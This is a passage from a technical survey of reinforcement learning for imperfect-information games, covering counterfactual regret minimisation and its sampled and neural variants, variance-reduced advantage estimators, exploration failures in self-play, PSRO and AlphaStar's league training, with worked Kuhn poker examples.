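1. The algorithm calculates the counterfactual value of every action at every infoset, given the players' current policies.
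2. It subtracts the value of the player's current policy at that infoset. The difference is the regret for not having chosen that action every time, and the algorithm adds it to a running total.
3. It sets the next policy by regret matching, which gives each action a probability proportional to its total regret. Actions with negative totals get zero, and if no total is positive, the player chooses at random.

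The counterfactual value of action a at infoset I is

$$v_i(I,a)=\sum_{h\in I}\pi_{-i}(h)\,u_i(h,a)$$

where h runs over the situations in I, π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead to h, and u is the player's average payoff after taking action a there. The formula leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if it had been trying to reach this infoset.

In Kuhn poker, suppose both players start by choosing at random, and player 1 has passed with the Queen and faces a bet. Each deal has probability 1/6 and player 2 bets half the time, so the cases where player 2 holds the Jack and the King each have a weight of 1/12. Calling is worth 2/12 − 2/12 = 0 and folding is worth −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6. The current policy calls half the time and is worth −1/12. The regret is +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, so in the next iteration player 1 always calls here. Such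 swings continue, but in two-player zero-sum games the average policy converges to a Nash equilibrium.

### Sampling the tree

Going through the whole tree is easy with thirty possible plays, but it takes longer in larger games. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*, Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues (2009) tried it on a seven-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, whose tree has 98 million positions, and one iteration took 110 seconds. They introduced Monte Carlo CFR, which visits only a sample of the tree in each iteration. Its estimates equal the true counterfactual values on average.

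One version, external sampling, draws one action for the opponent and one outcome for each chance event, but tries every action of the player it is updating. It therefore needs a simulator that can return to an earlier decision. Outcome sampling plays a single episode from start to finish, as an agent without a simulator must. Its estimate is

$$\tilde v_i(I,a)=\frac{\pi_{-i}(h)\,\pi(ha\to z)\,u_i(z)}{q(z)}$$

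if the episode z passes through situation h in I and then action a, and zero otherwise. Here π(ha→z) is the probability that the current policies and chance continue from there to z, and q(z) is the probability of sampling the whole episode. This division, called importance weighting, makes up for all the episodes in which the learner did something else. If the opponent simply follows its current policy, its probabilities and those of chance cancel, so the learner doesn't need to know them. It divides only by the probabilities of its own sampled choices.

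In Goofspiel, an iteration took 150 milliseconds with external sampling and 150 microseconds with outcome sampling. Both sampling methods brought exploitability below 0.5 after visiting a few million positions, while full CFR needed 2.5 billion. But outcome sampling did worse than full CFR in a version of noughts and crosses in which players learn of each move one turn late.

The guarantees are also stronger for external sampling, which needs only a constant factor more iterations than full CFR. For outcome sampling, the regret bound is larger by a factor of 1/δ, where δ is the lowest probability with which the learner samples any episode that chance and the opponent allow. Since regret per iteration falls as 1/√T after T iterations, the number of iterations needed to guarantee a given regret grows as 1/δ².

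### What a rare path costs

Suppose a policy always follows one particular line through ten decisions and earns 1 at the end. The learner wants to estimate the value of this policy, but it explores by choosing between two actions at random each time. It completes the line in one episode out of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In that episode it records a payoff of 1 × 1,024, and in all the others it records zero. The average is correct:

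$$\frac{1}{1024}\times 1024=1,\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{1024}\times 1024^2-1^2=1023$$

After 100 episodes, there is a 91% chance that the learner has recorded only zeros. If it has completed the line once, its estimate is 10.24, about ten times the true value.

| Decisions in the line | Weight | Variance | Episodes for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 102,300 |
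| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 105 million |

The game in this example has no luck and no opponent, so all the noise comes from the learner's own exploration. Balanced exploration, described earlier, raises the smallest probabilities in lopsided trees, but in an even tree like this one it is the same as choosing at random.

### Subtracting a prediction

A learner that can already predict roughly what an action will earn needs to sample only the error in its prediction. Schmid, Burch and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, added such predictions, called baselines, to Monte Carlo CFR. The new estimate for action a is

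$$\hat u(h,a)=\begin{cases}b(I,a)+\dfrac{\hat u(ha)-b(I,a)}{\xi(a)} & \text{if the learner took } a\\[2mm] b(I,a) & \text{if it took another action}\end{cases}$$

where b is the baseline, ξ(a) is the probability of sampling the action, and û(ha) is the estimate for the situation that follows. The algorithm starts at the end of the episode and works backwards, so each estimate builds on the improved one after it.

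In the ten-decision example, suppose the baseline for every action on the line is 0.9. The final estimate is then 0.9 in 1,023 episodes out of 1,024, and 0.9 + 0.1 × 1,024 = 103.3 in the remaining one. The average is still 1, but the variance drops from 1,023 to about 10.2. A baseline of exactly 1 would remove the variance, while a baseline of −1 would make it four times the original 1,023. A bad baseline therefore slows learning but doesn't bias the estimate.

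Schmid and colleagues used a running average of earlier estimates as the baseline, with each new estimate counting for half. In Leduc poker, the variance fell by three orders of magnitude. The lower variance also let them combine sampling with CFR+, a faster variant that keeps regret totals from dropping below zero. In one million iterations, this combination matched the exploitability that ordinary Monte Carlo CFR reached in about 250 million. Most of the gain disappeared if the baseline was the same for all actions at an infoset, or if the estimates did not build on one another.

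These baselines reduce only the noise from choices made after the decision being updated. To update an infoset, the algorithm still divides by the probability of reaching it.

### Deep CFR and DREAM

All these versions keep a table of regrets and learn nothing about infosets they have not visited. For large games, programmers used to group similar situations by hand before running CFR. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, point out that this grouping often relies on knowledge specific to the game and can miss important details of strategy. Their method, Deep CFR, trains a neural network to predict the regrets, so it can estimate them at infosets it has never visited. It collects training data by external sampling, so it needs a simulator that can return to earlier decisions.

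*DREAM* (Steinberger, Lerer and Brown, 2020) removed that requirement. The method samples a single action at each decision and uses a second neural network, which receives both players' private cards during training, as the baseline. This network is trained to predict the reward plus the average predicted value of the next actions, weighted by the current policy. DREAM has no baseline for chance events, because averaging over the possible cards would require knowing their odds.

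In Leduc poker, DREAM matched a version of Deep CFR that used a perfect simulator, when both visited about the same number of positions per iteration. Without its baseline, DREAM did poorly. DREAM also needed about a hundred times fewer samples than Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP), an earlier method that learns from single episodes.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Steinberger and colleagues' regret bound contains the factor (A/ε)^d, where A is the number of actions, d is the number of decisions a player makes in a row, and ε is the share of random exploration. With two actions, ten decisions and ε = 0.5, this factor is about one million. Leduc poker games are too short for this factor to matter much.

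### ESCHER

McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *ESCHER*, got rid of importance weights altogether. Their method trains a network to predict the value q(h,a) of each action in the full situation h, including the hidden cards. It then takes the regret directly from these predictions:

$$\hat r(I,a)=q(h,a)-\sum_{b}\pi(b\mid I)\,q(h,b)$$

The actual result of the episode does not appear in this formula. Results matter only as training data for the value network.

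ESCHER also avoids dividing by the probability of reaching the infoset. When it updates a player, that player explores with a fixed policy, so the player's own choices lead to a given infoset with the same probability in every iteration. Leaving out the division therefore shrinks all the regrets there by the same factor. Regret matching depends only on the proportions between regrets, so total regrets of 3 and 1 lead to probabilities of 75% and 25%, as would totals 1,024 times smaller. If the exploration policy changed between iterations, the factor would change too, and the learner could not simply add up the regrets.

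McAleer and colleagues measured the variance of all the regret estimates in each iteration and averaged it over the first five iterations. They also tested two hybrids, each adding one feature of DREAM back into ESCHER. In Dark Hex, players try to connect two sides of a board without seeing each other's stones.

| Method | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Dark Hex, 5 × 5 board |
|---|---|---|
| ESCHER | 0.26 | 0.13 |
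| ESCHER with baselines corrected by sampled results | 41 | 330 |
| ESCHER with weights for reaching the infoset | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁵ |
| DREAM | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁸ |

These figures overstate the practical difference, because dividing by a small constant enlarges the true regrets along with the noise. But very unequal scales are still a problem for a neural network, which has to fit all infosets with the same weights.

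The methods played Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe about equally well. In dark chess, where players see only part of the board, ESCHER won more than 90% of its games against both DREAM and NFSP, which were no better than random players after the same amount of training. McAleer and colleagues could not calculate exploitability in games this large, so these wins do not show that ESCHER was close to equilibrium.

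ESCHER replaces variance with a risk of bias. If the value network is wrong, its regret estimates will be too, and more episodes help only if they improve the network. The main convergence theorem assumes exact values, although a second result allows for errors. The method also needs separate episodes to train the value network, and infosets that the fixed policy rarely reaches still get few updates.

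### Why a perfect critic leaves noise

Policy-gradient methods have a similar problem when they estimate an action's advantage over the average action. PPO normally uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE). With V(s) as the critic's prediction for state s and no discounting of later rewards, the estimate is

$$\hat A^{\text{GAE}}_t=\sum_{k\ge0}\lambda^k\,\delta_{t+k},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

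Each δ is the amount by which the reward plus the new prediction exceeds the old prediction at one step. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later values of δ count. The estimate relies entirely on the critic's next prediction at λ = 0 and uses the full result of the episode at λ = 1.

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) shows that this estimate can stay noisy even with a perfect critic. Its example is matching pennies with payoffs of +1 and −1. Player 1 chooses first, and player 2 then chooses without seeing that choice. At equilibrium both choose at random, so every state has a value of 0 until player 2 has moved, and both of player 1's actions have an advantage of 0.

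Suppose player 1 chooses heads and λ is 1. The surprise is 0, because the value is 0 both before and after the choice. Player 2's move then produces a surprise of +1 or −1, and GAE adds it to the estimate for player 1's choice. The estimate is therefore always wrong by 1, although it is correct on average. If player 2 could see the first coin, it would always choose the other side. Player 1 would lose every time, and a perfect critic would predict this, so the estimate would have no noise.

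A single agent in a fully visible environment usually needs less randomness as it improves, so this noise fades. In poker or matching pennies, the noise never goes away because good players must keep choosing at random.

### Averaging over future actions

Fan and Farina's alternative, Q-boosting, uses a critic that predicts the value Q(s,a) of each action. The value of a state is then the average over actions under the current policy, and the estimate becomes

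$$\hat A^{\text{boost}}_t=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)+\sum_{k\ge0}\lambda^k\,\delta^+_{t+k}$$

$$\delta^+_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t),\qquad V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

The surprise δ⁺ compares what happened with the prediction for the action the player took. In matching pennies, if player 2 also chooses heads, the reward and the critic's prediction for heads are both +1. If player 2 chooses tails, both are −1. The surprise is zero either way, so the estimate is exactly 0.

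| Player 2's choice after heads | Reward | GAE | Q-boosting | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The method also averages over future cards, because Fan and Farina treat the dealer as another player with a known policy.

Suppose the critic wrongly predicts 0.9 when both coins show heads. If its other predictions are consistent with this one, the estimate for player 1's heads is 0.075 when player 2 matches and −0.025 when it does not. The variance is 0.0025, compared with 1 for GAE. The average is 0.025 instead of 0, but the average for tails is also 0.025, and adding the same amount to every action's estimate leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged.

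Fan and Farina proved that, with λ = 1, the expected gradient is correct however inaccurate the Q-critic is. They also proved that, for any λ above zero, a sufficiently accurate Q-critic gives a smaller average squared error than GAE with a perfect critic, as long as some future actions differ in value. In matching pennies, a Q-critic is accurate enough if every prediction is within 0.25 of the true value.

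### Variance-reduced policy optimisation

Fan and Farina used this estimator in PPO to create Variance-Reduced Policy Optimization (VRPO). VRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update and adds a penalty that pulls policies towards uniform play. The critic receives all players' information and also trains on stored episodes from up to 64 earlier iterations. Calculating V requires a prediction for every available action, which would be slow in the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu, where a player may have thousands of legal moves, so Fan and Farina split each move into a series of smaller choices with at most 35 options each. VRPO took 4% to 9% longer per iteration than the same training with an ordinary critic.

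The first tests of VRPO used versions of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, Dark Hex and liar's dice with 23 to 52 million infosets. Each method trained on about four million episodes. In all three games, VRPO was more than 15% less exploitable than every other policy-gradient method tested.

Part of this lead depends on the strength of the pull towards uniform play. The main comparison used the setting that suits VRPO best, while most of the other methods did better with a weaker pull. If each method uses its own best setting from Fan and Farina's tests, VRPO's lead over the best competitor shrinks to about 9% in Dark Hex, 14% in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 3% in liar's dice, where the difference is smaller than the statistical error. With the weakest pull they tried, VRPO was the worst of the five methods in every game.

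In Dou Dizhu, one player, the landlord, plays against two others. VRPO overtook PerfectDou, previously the strongest program, after about 40% of the timesteps PerfectDou took to train. By the end it was winning by an average of 0.152 points per game. VRPO learned only from final results, without the kind of hand-designed training signal PerfectDou relied on. The two programs differ in more than their advantage estimates, so the match does not show how much of the improvement came from Q-boosting.

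In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, VRPO played a million hands against the poker program Slumbot and won an average of 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Fan and Farina say this is not a decisive win. If the ±19 is one standard error, as in their other results, the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 19 big blinds, several hundred times the average gain. Unlike many strong poker programs, VRPO did not search during play.

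### Critics that see the hidden cards

VRPO's critic, like DREAM's baseline and the critics in several other methods, uses information that the players do not have. MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) gives PPO a critic that sees every agent's information during training, and PerfectDou used this approach to train on complete deals. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which is designed for teams, uses a critic to predict the value of the team's joint action. It then compares that value with the average value over one agent's alternatives while the teammates' actions stay the same. For example, if a door opens only when two robots push together and one does nothing, the other gets no blame for pushing.

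A critic that sees everything can reduce noise from the outcome but add noise from the hidden situation. Suppose both players in Kuhn poker are at equilibrium, and player 1 holds the Queen, faces a bet and calls half the time. Player 2 holds the Jack for a quarter of these bets and the King for the other three quarters. Calling and folding both lose 1 on average, so each action has an advantage of 0. The table compares three ways to estimate this advantage with perfect critics.

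| Estimate of the advantage | Call against Jack, King | Fold against Jack, King | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result minus the average for a Queen here | +3, −1 | 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| Result minus the average for the actual two cards | +1.5, −0.5 | −1.5, +0.5 | 0.75 |
| Average for this action with a Queen, minus the average for a Queen | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The critic that sees both cards halves the first method's variance, while a critic that knows only the Queen and predicts each action's value separately eliminates it. Q-boosting with a full-information critic gives the values in the middle row. It removes the noise from future choices but not from the cards already dealt.

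The best estimate in this table is also the hardest to keep up to date. If player 2 stops bluffing, the average result of calling with a Queen drops from −1 to −2, and a critic that sees only the Queen has to learn this from new episodes. A critic that sees both cards has nothing to relearn, because calling still wins 2 against a Jack and loses 2 against a King. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same trade-off in general terms. Centralised critics have more stable values to learn, but the policy updates vary more because they have to average over the other agents. According to the paper, neither kind is likely to be better everywhere.

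*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a critic using all agents' histories gives the same expected policy gradient as one using a single agent's history, but with higher variance in theory. It also proves that a critic given only the current state can bias the gradient. Suppose a robot can read a sign that shows which of two doors is safe. Reading the sign changes the robot's information but not the state of the room, so this critic predicts the same value before and after, and a gradient estimate that relies on those predictions gives the robot no credit for reading. A critic given both the state and the history avoids this bias. It has the highest variance in theory but often works well in practice because its values are easier to learn. VRPO's critic also avoids the bias because its input includes everything each player has observed.

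Fan and Farina's experiments suggest that full information helps mainly when the advantage estimate uses it well. In all three mid-sized games, MAPPO's exploitability at the usual λ of 0.95 was within 10% of that of independent PPO, whose critics each see only one player's information. Setting λ to 0, which makes the estimate rely entirely on the critic's next prediction, improved MAPPO and worsened independent PPO in every game. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, independent PPO's exploitability rose from 0.120 to 0.220.

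## Why does self-play miss important parts of a game?

In self-play, the agents' own policies determine which situations they encounter. Less noisy estimates help an agent learn more from the episodes it plays, but not about situations that never come up. Agents can miss important parts of a game because the reward comes at the end of a long, exact sequence of actions, because no current policy reaches those parts, or because their opponents are too similar to expose a weakness.

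### Rewards at the end of a long sequence

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map that they see only in part. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. To benefit from aircraft, the agent would have to construct the right buildings, produce the aircraft and then control them well, which takes thousands of steps. A clumsy attempt wastes resources and makes the agent more likely to lose, so it learns to avoid aircraft.

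Random exploration can fail even in a simple game. Suppose an agent on a grid must reach a square 20 steps away in exactly 20 moves, and each move is up, down, left, right or staying put. If the square lies in a straight line, random moves succeed on average once in 5^20 attempts, or about 95 trillion. If it lies on a diagonal, there are 184,756 shortest routes, but the chance is still only about one in 516 million. Every failure earns the same reward, so the agent can't learn which moves are better until it succeeds once.

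### Infosets that current policies never reach

One of player 1's equilibrium policies for Kuhn poker (α = 0) is to always pass at its first move. Suppose self-play has arrived at this policy, and player 2 plays correctly after a pass. Player 2 then never faces a bet, so its policy for that situation stays untrained. If it would call half the time with any card, the self-play results still look perfect, because player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand, exactly as at equilibrium. But an opponent who always bets would win an average of half a unit per hand against player 2.

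In Kuhn poker, a few random bets would reach the parts of the game that self-play misses. In a larger game, reaching them may take several unusual moves in a row, each of which loses unless the others follow. A neural network may carry over sensible play from similar information sets, but this is never tested during training.

### Opponents who are too alike

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) measured how much agents depend on the opponents they trained with. It trained pairs of agents to play laser tag with a limited field of view, then paired agents from separate runs that differed only in their random seed. The two players' combined score fell by 34% on one small map, from 30.4 to 20.0, and by 72% on another, from 20.2 to 5.7. The agents had adapted to the particular opponent they trained with.

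Designers often respond to these gaps by adding opponents from outside self-play. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes racing agents that met their own earlier versions in 75% of training episodes. In the rest, they met 20 fixed policies, including four that drove for the best lap time and ignored other vehicles. *AlphaExploitem* similarly adds hand-written, deliberately flawed poker players to a league of strong ones. Both methods widen the range of opponents, but only to styles that the designers thought of or earlier runs produced.

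### Why rewarding novelty does not settle the matter

When one agent learns alone, a common remedy is a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching situations it has rarely visited. The bonus may shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of earlier visits. The bonus suits a fixed environment because an agent that has tried an action often enough has an accurate estimate of its value.

When opponents learn too, what an agent has learned about them goes out of date. Player 1 in Kuhn poker may have bluffed with the Jack a thousand times against a player 2 who called with every Queen. If player 2 starts folding the Queen, bluffing becomes worthwhile, but the count-based bonus for trying it has shrunk to about 3% of its original size. In a large game, the bonus also rewards visiting many new situations that would not change anyone's decisions. Visit counts don't measure how opponents would respond,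 which determines what an agent should test.

Unusual play also changes what an action reveals about hidden information. At equilibrium, player 1 can bet every King and a third of its Jacks, which makes calling and folding equally good for a player 2 who holds the Queen. Suppose a novelty bonus makes player 1 bet half its Jacks. Calling then loses only 2/3 on average, while folding still loses 1, so player 2 learns to call with every Queen. After training, an opponent who bets only Kings wins 1/18 per hand from this player 2 instead of losing 1/18. Many self-play methods pull play towards uniform, which can cause a similar distortion.

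### Starting from the middle of recorded games

With recordings of other players, agents can skip the long sequence by starting games from recorded states. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this idea DAGS. It requires a simulator that can load any saved state.

1. The designer collects games between competent players and saves the complete states along the way, including everything hidden from the players.
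2. At the start of each training episode, the program loads a random saved state with probability β. Otherwise, it starts the game normally.
3. Each player receives only its own observation of that state, and both play on with their current policies.
4. PPO updates the policies from these episodes as usual.

In the grid example, about one in twenty saved states is one move away from the square, and a random move from there succeeds one time in five. An agent that has learned the last move can then learn the one before it, and so on back to the start. The recorded players need to carry out their plans well, even if they choose poor plans. DAGS also uses only the states they reached, whereas imitating them would require a record of their actions.

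To test the method, Lanier and colleagues added grid navigation to Kuhn poker and a four-card version of Goofspiel. To bet, for example, a player must walk to the betting square. The squares are 10 steps away in one version and 20 in a harder one, and the time limit allows no wasted moves. A player who reaches no square in time forfeits and loses one unit more than the worst ordinary result, for a total loss of three units in Kuhn poker. Because players do not see each other walk, the researchers can calculate how often a policy reaches each square, convert that policy into one for the original card game, and compute its exact exploitability.

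The recordings were 1,000 games played by a script that chose its card-game actions at random and then walked the shortest route. Each agent trained for 16 million steps. Without navigation, agents reached similarly low exploitability with and without DAGS. With 10-step walks, ordinary self-play in Goofspiel got stuck at an exploitability of about 4 to 6, while DAGS brought it much lower. With 20-step walks, ordinary self-play stayed near 6.0 and learned nothing useful, while DAGS kept improving in both games. Sixteen million steps allow about 800,000 walks of 20 steps, so an agent that moved at random would most likely never reach a single square.

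The figure of 16 million steps understates the total computation. Lanier and colleagues tuned the regularisation separately for each combination of method, game and β, using 56 or 200 training runs, and kept the settings with the lowest final exploitability. A designer cannot compute exploitability in a large game. The script chose every action equally often, so its recordings covered the whole game, but recordings of people would leave out any strategy that people don't play.

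### How resets distort beliefs

Starting in the middle of a game can also teach the wrong strategy. Lanier and colleagues show this with a game in which player 1 chooses an action and player 2 then chooses without seeing it. The entries are player 1's payoffs.

| | Player 2: action 1 | Player 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: action 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Player 1: action 2 | 1 | −10 |

At equilibrium, both players choose action 1 with probability 11/13, or about 85%. If player 1 chose it less often, player 2 would always choose action 2, which wins 10 units whenever player 1 has chosen action 2.

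Suppose the recorded players chose at random. Half the saved states are then at the start of the game, and half are at player 2's decision, with each of player 1's actions equally common. With β = 1, half of all episodes therefore begin at player 2's decision, and player 2 cannot tell which episodes these are. Even if player 1 always picks action 1 when it has the choice, player 2 faces that action only 75% of the time. This is below 85%, so player 2 always chooses action 2, and player 1's best reply is always action 1.

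In the original game, player 2 could gain two units by switching to action 1, so the exploitability of this pair of policies, averaged over the players, is 1. In the experiment, exploitability settled above 0.7.

Mixing in normal starts reduces the distortion but does not remove it. With β = 0.5, player 1 would choose action 1 about 96% of the time at the new equilibrium, which leaves an exploitability of about 0.12 in the original game.

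Lanier and colleagues fix this by adding a flag to both players' observations that shows whether the episode began normally or from a saved state. Player 2 can then learn a separate policy for each kind of episode, and the designer uses only the normal-start policies after training. If the players reach an equilibrium of the flagged game, their normal-start policies form an equilibrium of the original game for any β between 0 and 1. Both kinds of episode train the same network, so skills such as walking to a square can carry over, though the proof doesn't guarantee this. In the 20-step version of the counterexample, ordinary self-play failed to explore, and β = 1 produced the biased policies. Flagged training with β = 0.5 explored well and largely avoided the bias.

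The repair uses training time because some episodes must start normally. In the navigation versions of Goofspiel, β = 1 did better than β = 0.5, probably because most normal starts ended in a forfeit. Kuhn poker and Goofspiel also showed little sign of bias. But in a game too large to compute exploitability exactly, a designer could not detect the bias directly, so the flag is the safer choice.

### Searching over whole policies

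Better starting points do not improve the opponents. Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO) to find new opponents systematically by building up a collection of complete policies.

1. Each player starts with one policy, usually random play.
2. The program plays the policies in the collection against each other and records their average payoffs in a table.
3. It treats the table as a small game and computes a mixture of policies for each player, such as a Nash equilibrium of that game.
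4. For each player, reinforcement learning trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture.
5. The program adds the new policies to the collection and returns to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a collection that contains only rock is paper. The best mixture of rock and paper is all paper, so the next response is scissors. Once the collection contains all three, the best mixture is one third of each, and no new policy can beat it.

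The opponents stay fixed during step 4, so each new policy faces a stable environment. Unlike novelty bonuses, the search is aimed at policies that beat the current mixture. With exact best responses and equilibria, the method reaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game, although it may have to add every policy first. In practice, step 4 can add only policies that reinforcement learning can find. If building aircraft takes thousands of exact steps, a new policy trained from scratch will probably not learn to do it either.

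Infosets that no policy in the mixture reaches also remain a problem. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every stored policy a minimum probability in the mixture. In a parallel version of PSRO on Leduc poker, they got the lowest NashConv by spreading 40% of the probability evenly, so with ten policies each one appears at least 4% of the time. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025), in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, train new policies against a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires good play even in parts of the game that the equilibrium never reaches. In their experiments, which included a bargaining game, training converged faster this way than against an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

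### What each new best response costs

Every new policy requires a full training run, during which it may have to relearn the basics of the game. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) gave each player 10,000 episodes per response in poker, or two million episodes over 100 rounds with two players. In simulated physical games, they used 50,000 episodes per response and 50 rounds, or five million episodes in total. Filling in the payoff table takes additional computation, since 100 policies per player make 10,000 pairs.

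Bighashdel and colleagues halved the training required by letting both players learn from the same episodes. In each round, both players follow their current mixed strategies, and the program calculates a best response for each from those episodes. This worked in Kuhn poker but stalled in Leduc poker, because the episodes contained too little data on actions that those strategies rarely take.

Adding random actions helped a little. The best share was 10%, and above 40% the results were worse than with no random actions. Letting players sometimes follow the new response that was still in training worked much better. It helped most at a share of 50% and came close to ordinary PSRO with half as many training episodes. The comparison supports directed exploration over undirected variety, though it rests on three runs per method. The accompanying theorem gives no useful guarantee at the 50% share,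 because the error it allows is as large as the range of payoffs.

### Choosing which policy to add

A best response to the current mixture may be a poor addition to the collection. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that, for any rule that chooses the mixture from the payoff table alone, there is a game with 100 policies in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or adds all of them. In some of these games, a rule with access to the payoffs outside the table would need only three additions.

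Global PSRO trains responses to several different mixtures and estimates what each response would contribute. It provisionally adds each candidate to the collection separately and looks for the best mixture, meaning the one that is hardest to exploit. It keeps the candidate whose best mixture is least exploitable, along with the opponent it trained to test that mixture. The table shows estimates of the best mixture's exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel. The step counts include training on rejected candidates.

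| Method | After 38.4 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.160 | 0.046 |
| PSRO with a Nash mixture | 0.411 | 0.193 |
| The same, with a reward for diversity | 0.494 | 0.211 |
| PSRO with a uniform mixture | 0.369 | 0.230 |
| The same, with a reward for diversity | 0.341 | 0.149 |

Global PSRO did better after 38.4 million steps than standard PSRO after four times as many. Rewarding new policies for being different helped with one kind of mixture but not the other, so diversity alone is unreliable. In smaller games, choosing among Global PSRO's candidates at random removed much of the improvement, which suggests that selection matters more than variety.

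Each new policy also needs a suitable starting weight in the mixture. An earlier method, Online Double Oracle, updates the mixture by multiplicative weights and resets all weights to equal values whenever a policy is added. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new policy the weight it would have had if it had been in the mixture from the start. This is easy to calculate because a policy's total payoff against all past opponents equals its payoff against their average, multiplied by the number of rounds. If two existing policies have weights 2 and 1 and the new policy gets a weight of 3, the mixture becomes 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

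With k policies and T rounds, the upper bound on exploitability falls from about √(k ln k/T) to √(k/T), provided that new policies do not make up too much of the mixture. For 100 policies, this reduces the number of rounds needed to reach a given bound by a factor of about 4.6, ignoring constants. The new bound covers only opponents already in the collection, so it speeds up the mixing of existing policies but not the search for new ones. In experiments, Wang and colleagues often got better results by reducing the influence of the reconstructed history.

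### AlphaStar's human data and league

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program by Vinyals and colleagues, combined a search for new opponents with human data to learn strategies that require long sequences of actions. It first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept its policy close to the imitation policy. In some games, the agent also received a reward for following a strategy taken from the recordings, such as the order of the first 20 buildings and units. It could therefore practise with aircraft even while ground units were winning more games.

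Vinyals and colleagues tested these parts in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. The table gives Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead normally means about ten wins per loss.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation as the starting point | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for human strategies | 1,540 |

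Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's built-in "very easy" computer opponent, which had a rating of 418. Training it first to imitate human play raised its rating the most, by 871 points, and continuing to use human data during reinforcement learning added another 520.

To supply opponents, Vinyals and colleagues kept a league of frozen copies of past agents and trained three kinds of agent against it.

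| Agent | Opponents | Return to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself in 35% of games, past league members in 50%, and opponents it can no longer beat or past exploiters in 15% | Never |
| Main exploiter | The current main agents, or their earlier versions if it rarely wins | Each time a copy joins the league |
| League exploiter | All past league members | 25% chance each time a copy joins |

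Main agents and league exploiters play difficult opponents more often than easy ones. If an agent wins a fraction x of its games against an opponent, the program chooses that opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p. With p = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, it plays about 1%, 23% and 76% of its games against them. A uniform choice would waste a third of the games on the opponent it already beats 90% of the time.

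Exploiters do not have to be good all-round players, so a main exploiter may discover a surprise attack that beats the main agents but loses to everyone else. The main agents then have to learn a defence, while the exploiter starts again from the imitation policy and looks for another weakness. In the simplified setting, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The same additions raised a score for how well the whole league resists exploitation from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

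Ordinary self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 reached by mixing self-play with past opponents. However, its win rate against its toughest past version averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture. An agent can therefore have a high rating and still have weaknesses it had once overcome.

AlphaStar's full league trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised AI processors, or nearly 17,000 processor-days in total. Each agent played 16,000 matches at a time. The final versions ranked above 99.8% of active human players in anonymous games against varied opponents. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

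### Training an opponent to find the gaps

Exploiters can also test a finished agent. The tester freezes the agent's policy, trains a new opponent against it and measures how much that opponent wins. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports such a test on Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play with R-NaD. Exploiters won about 1.0 units per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against more experienced versions.

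These figures are lower bounds on what a perfect opponent could win. A successful attack proves that an agent can be exploited, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the agent is safe, because an exploiter trained by reinforcement learning may miss a long sequence of actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes exploiters trained with PPO to play the fighting game Street Fighter, which eventually beat every agent tested. PSRO and league training made agents more robust than the other methods did, but an exploiter still won about 94% of its games against the league-trained agent.

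## Why do teammates with partial views struggle to explore together?

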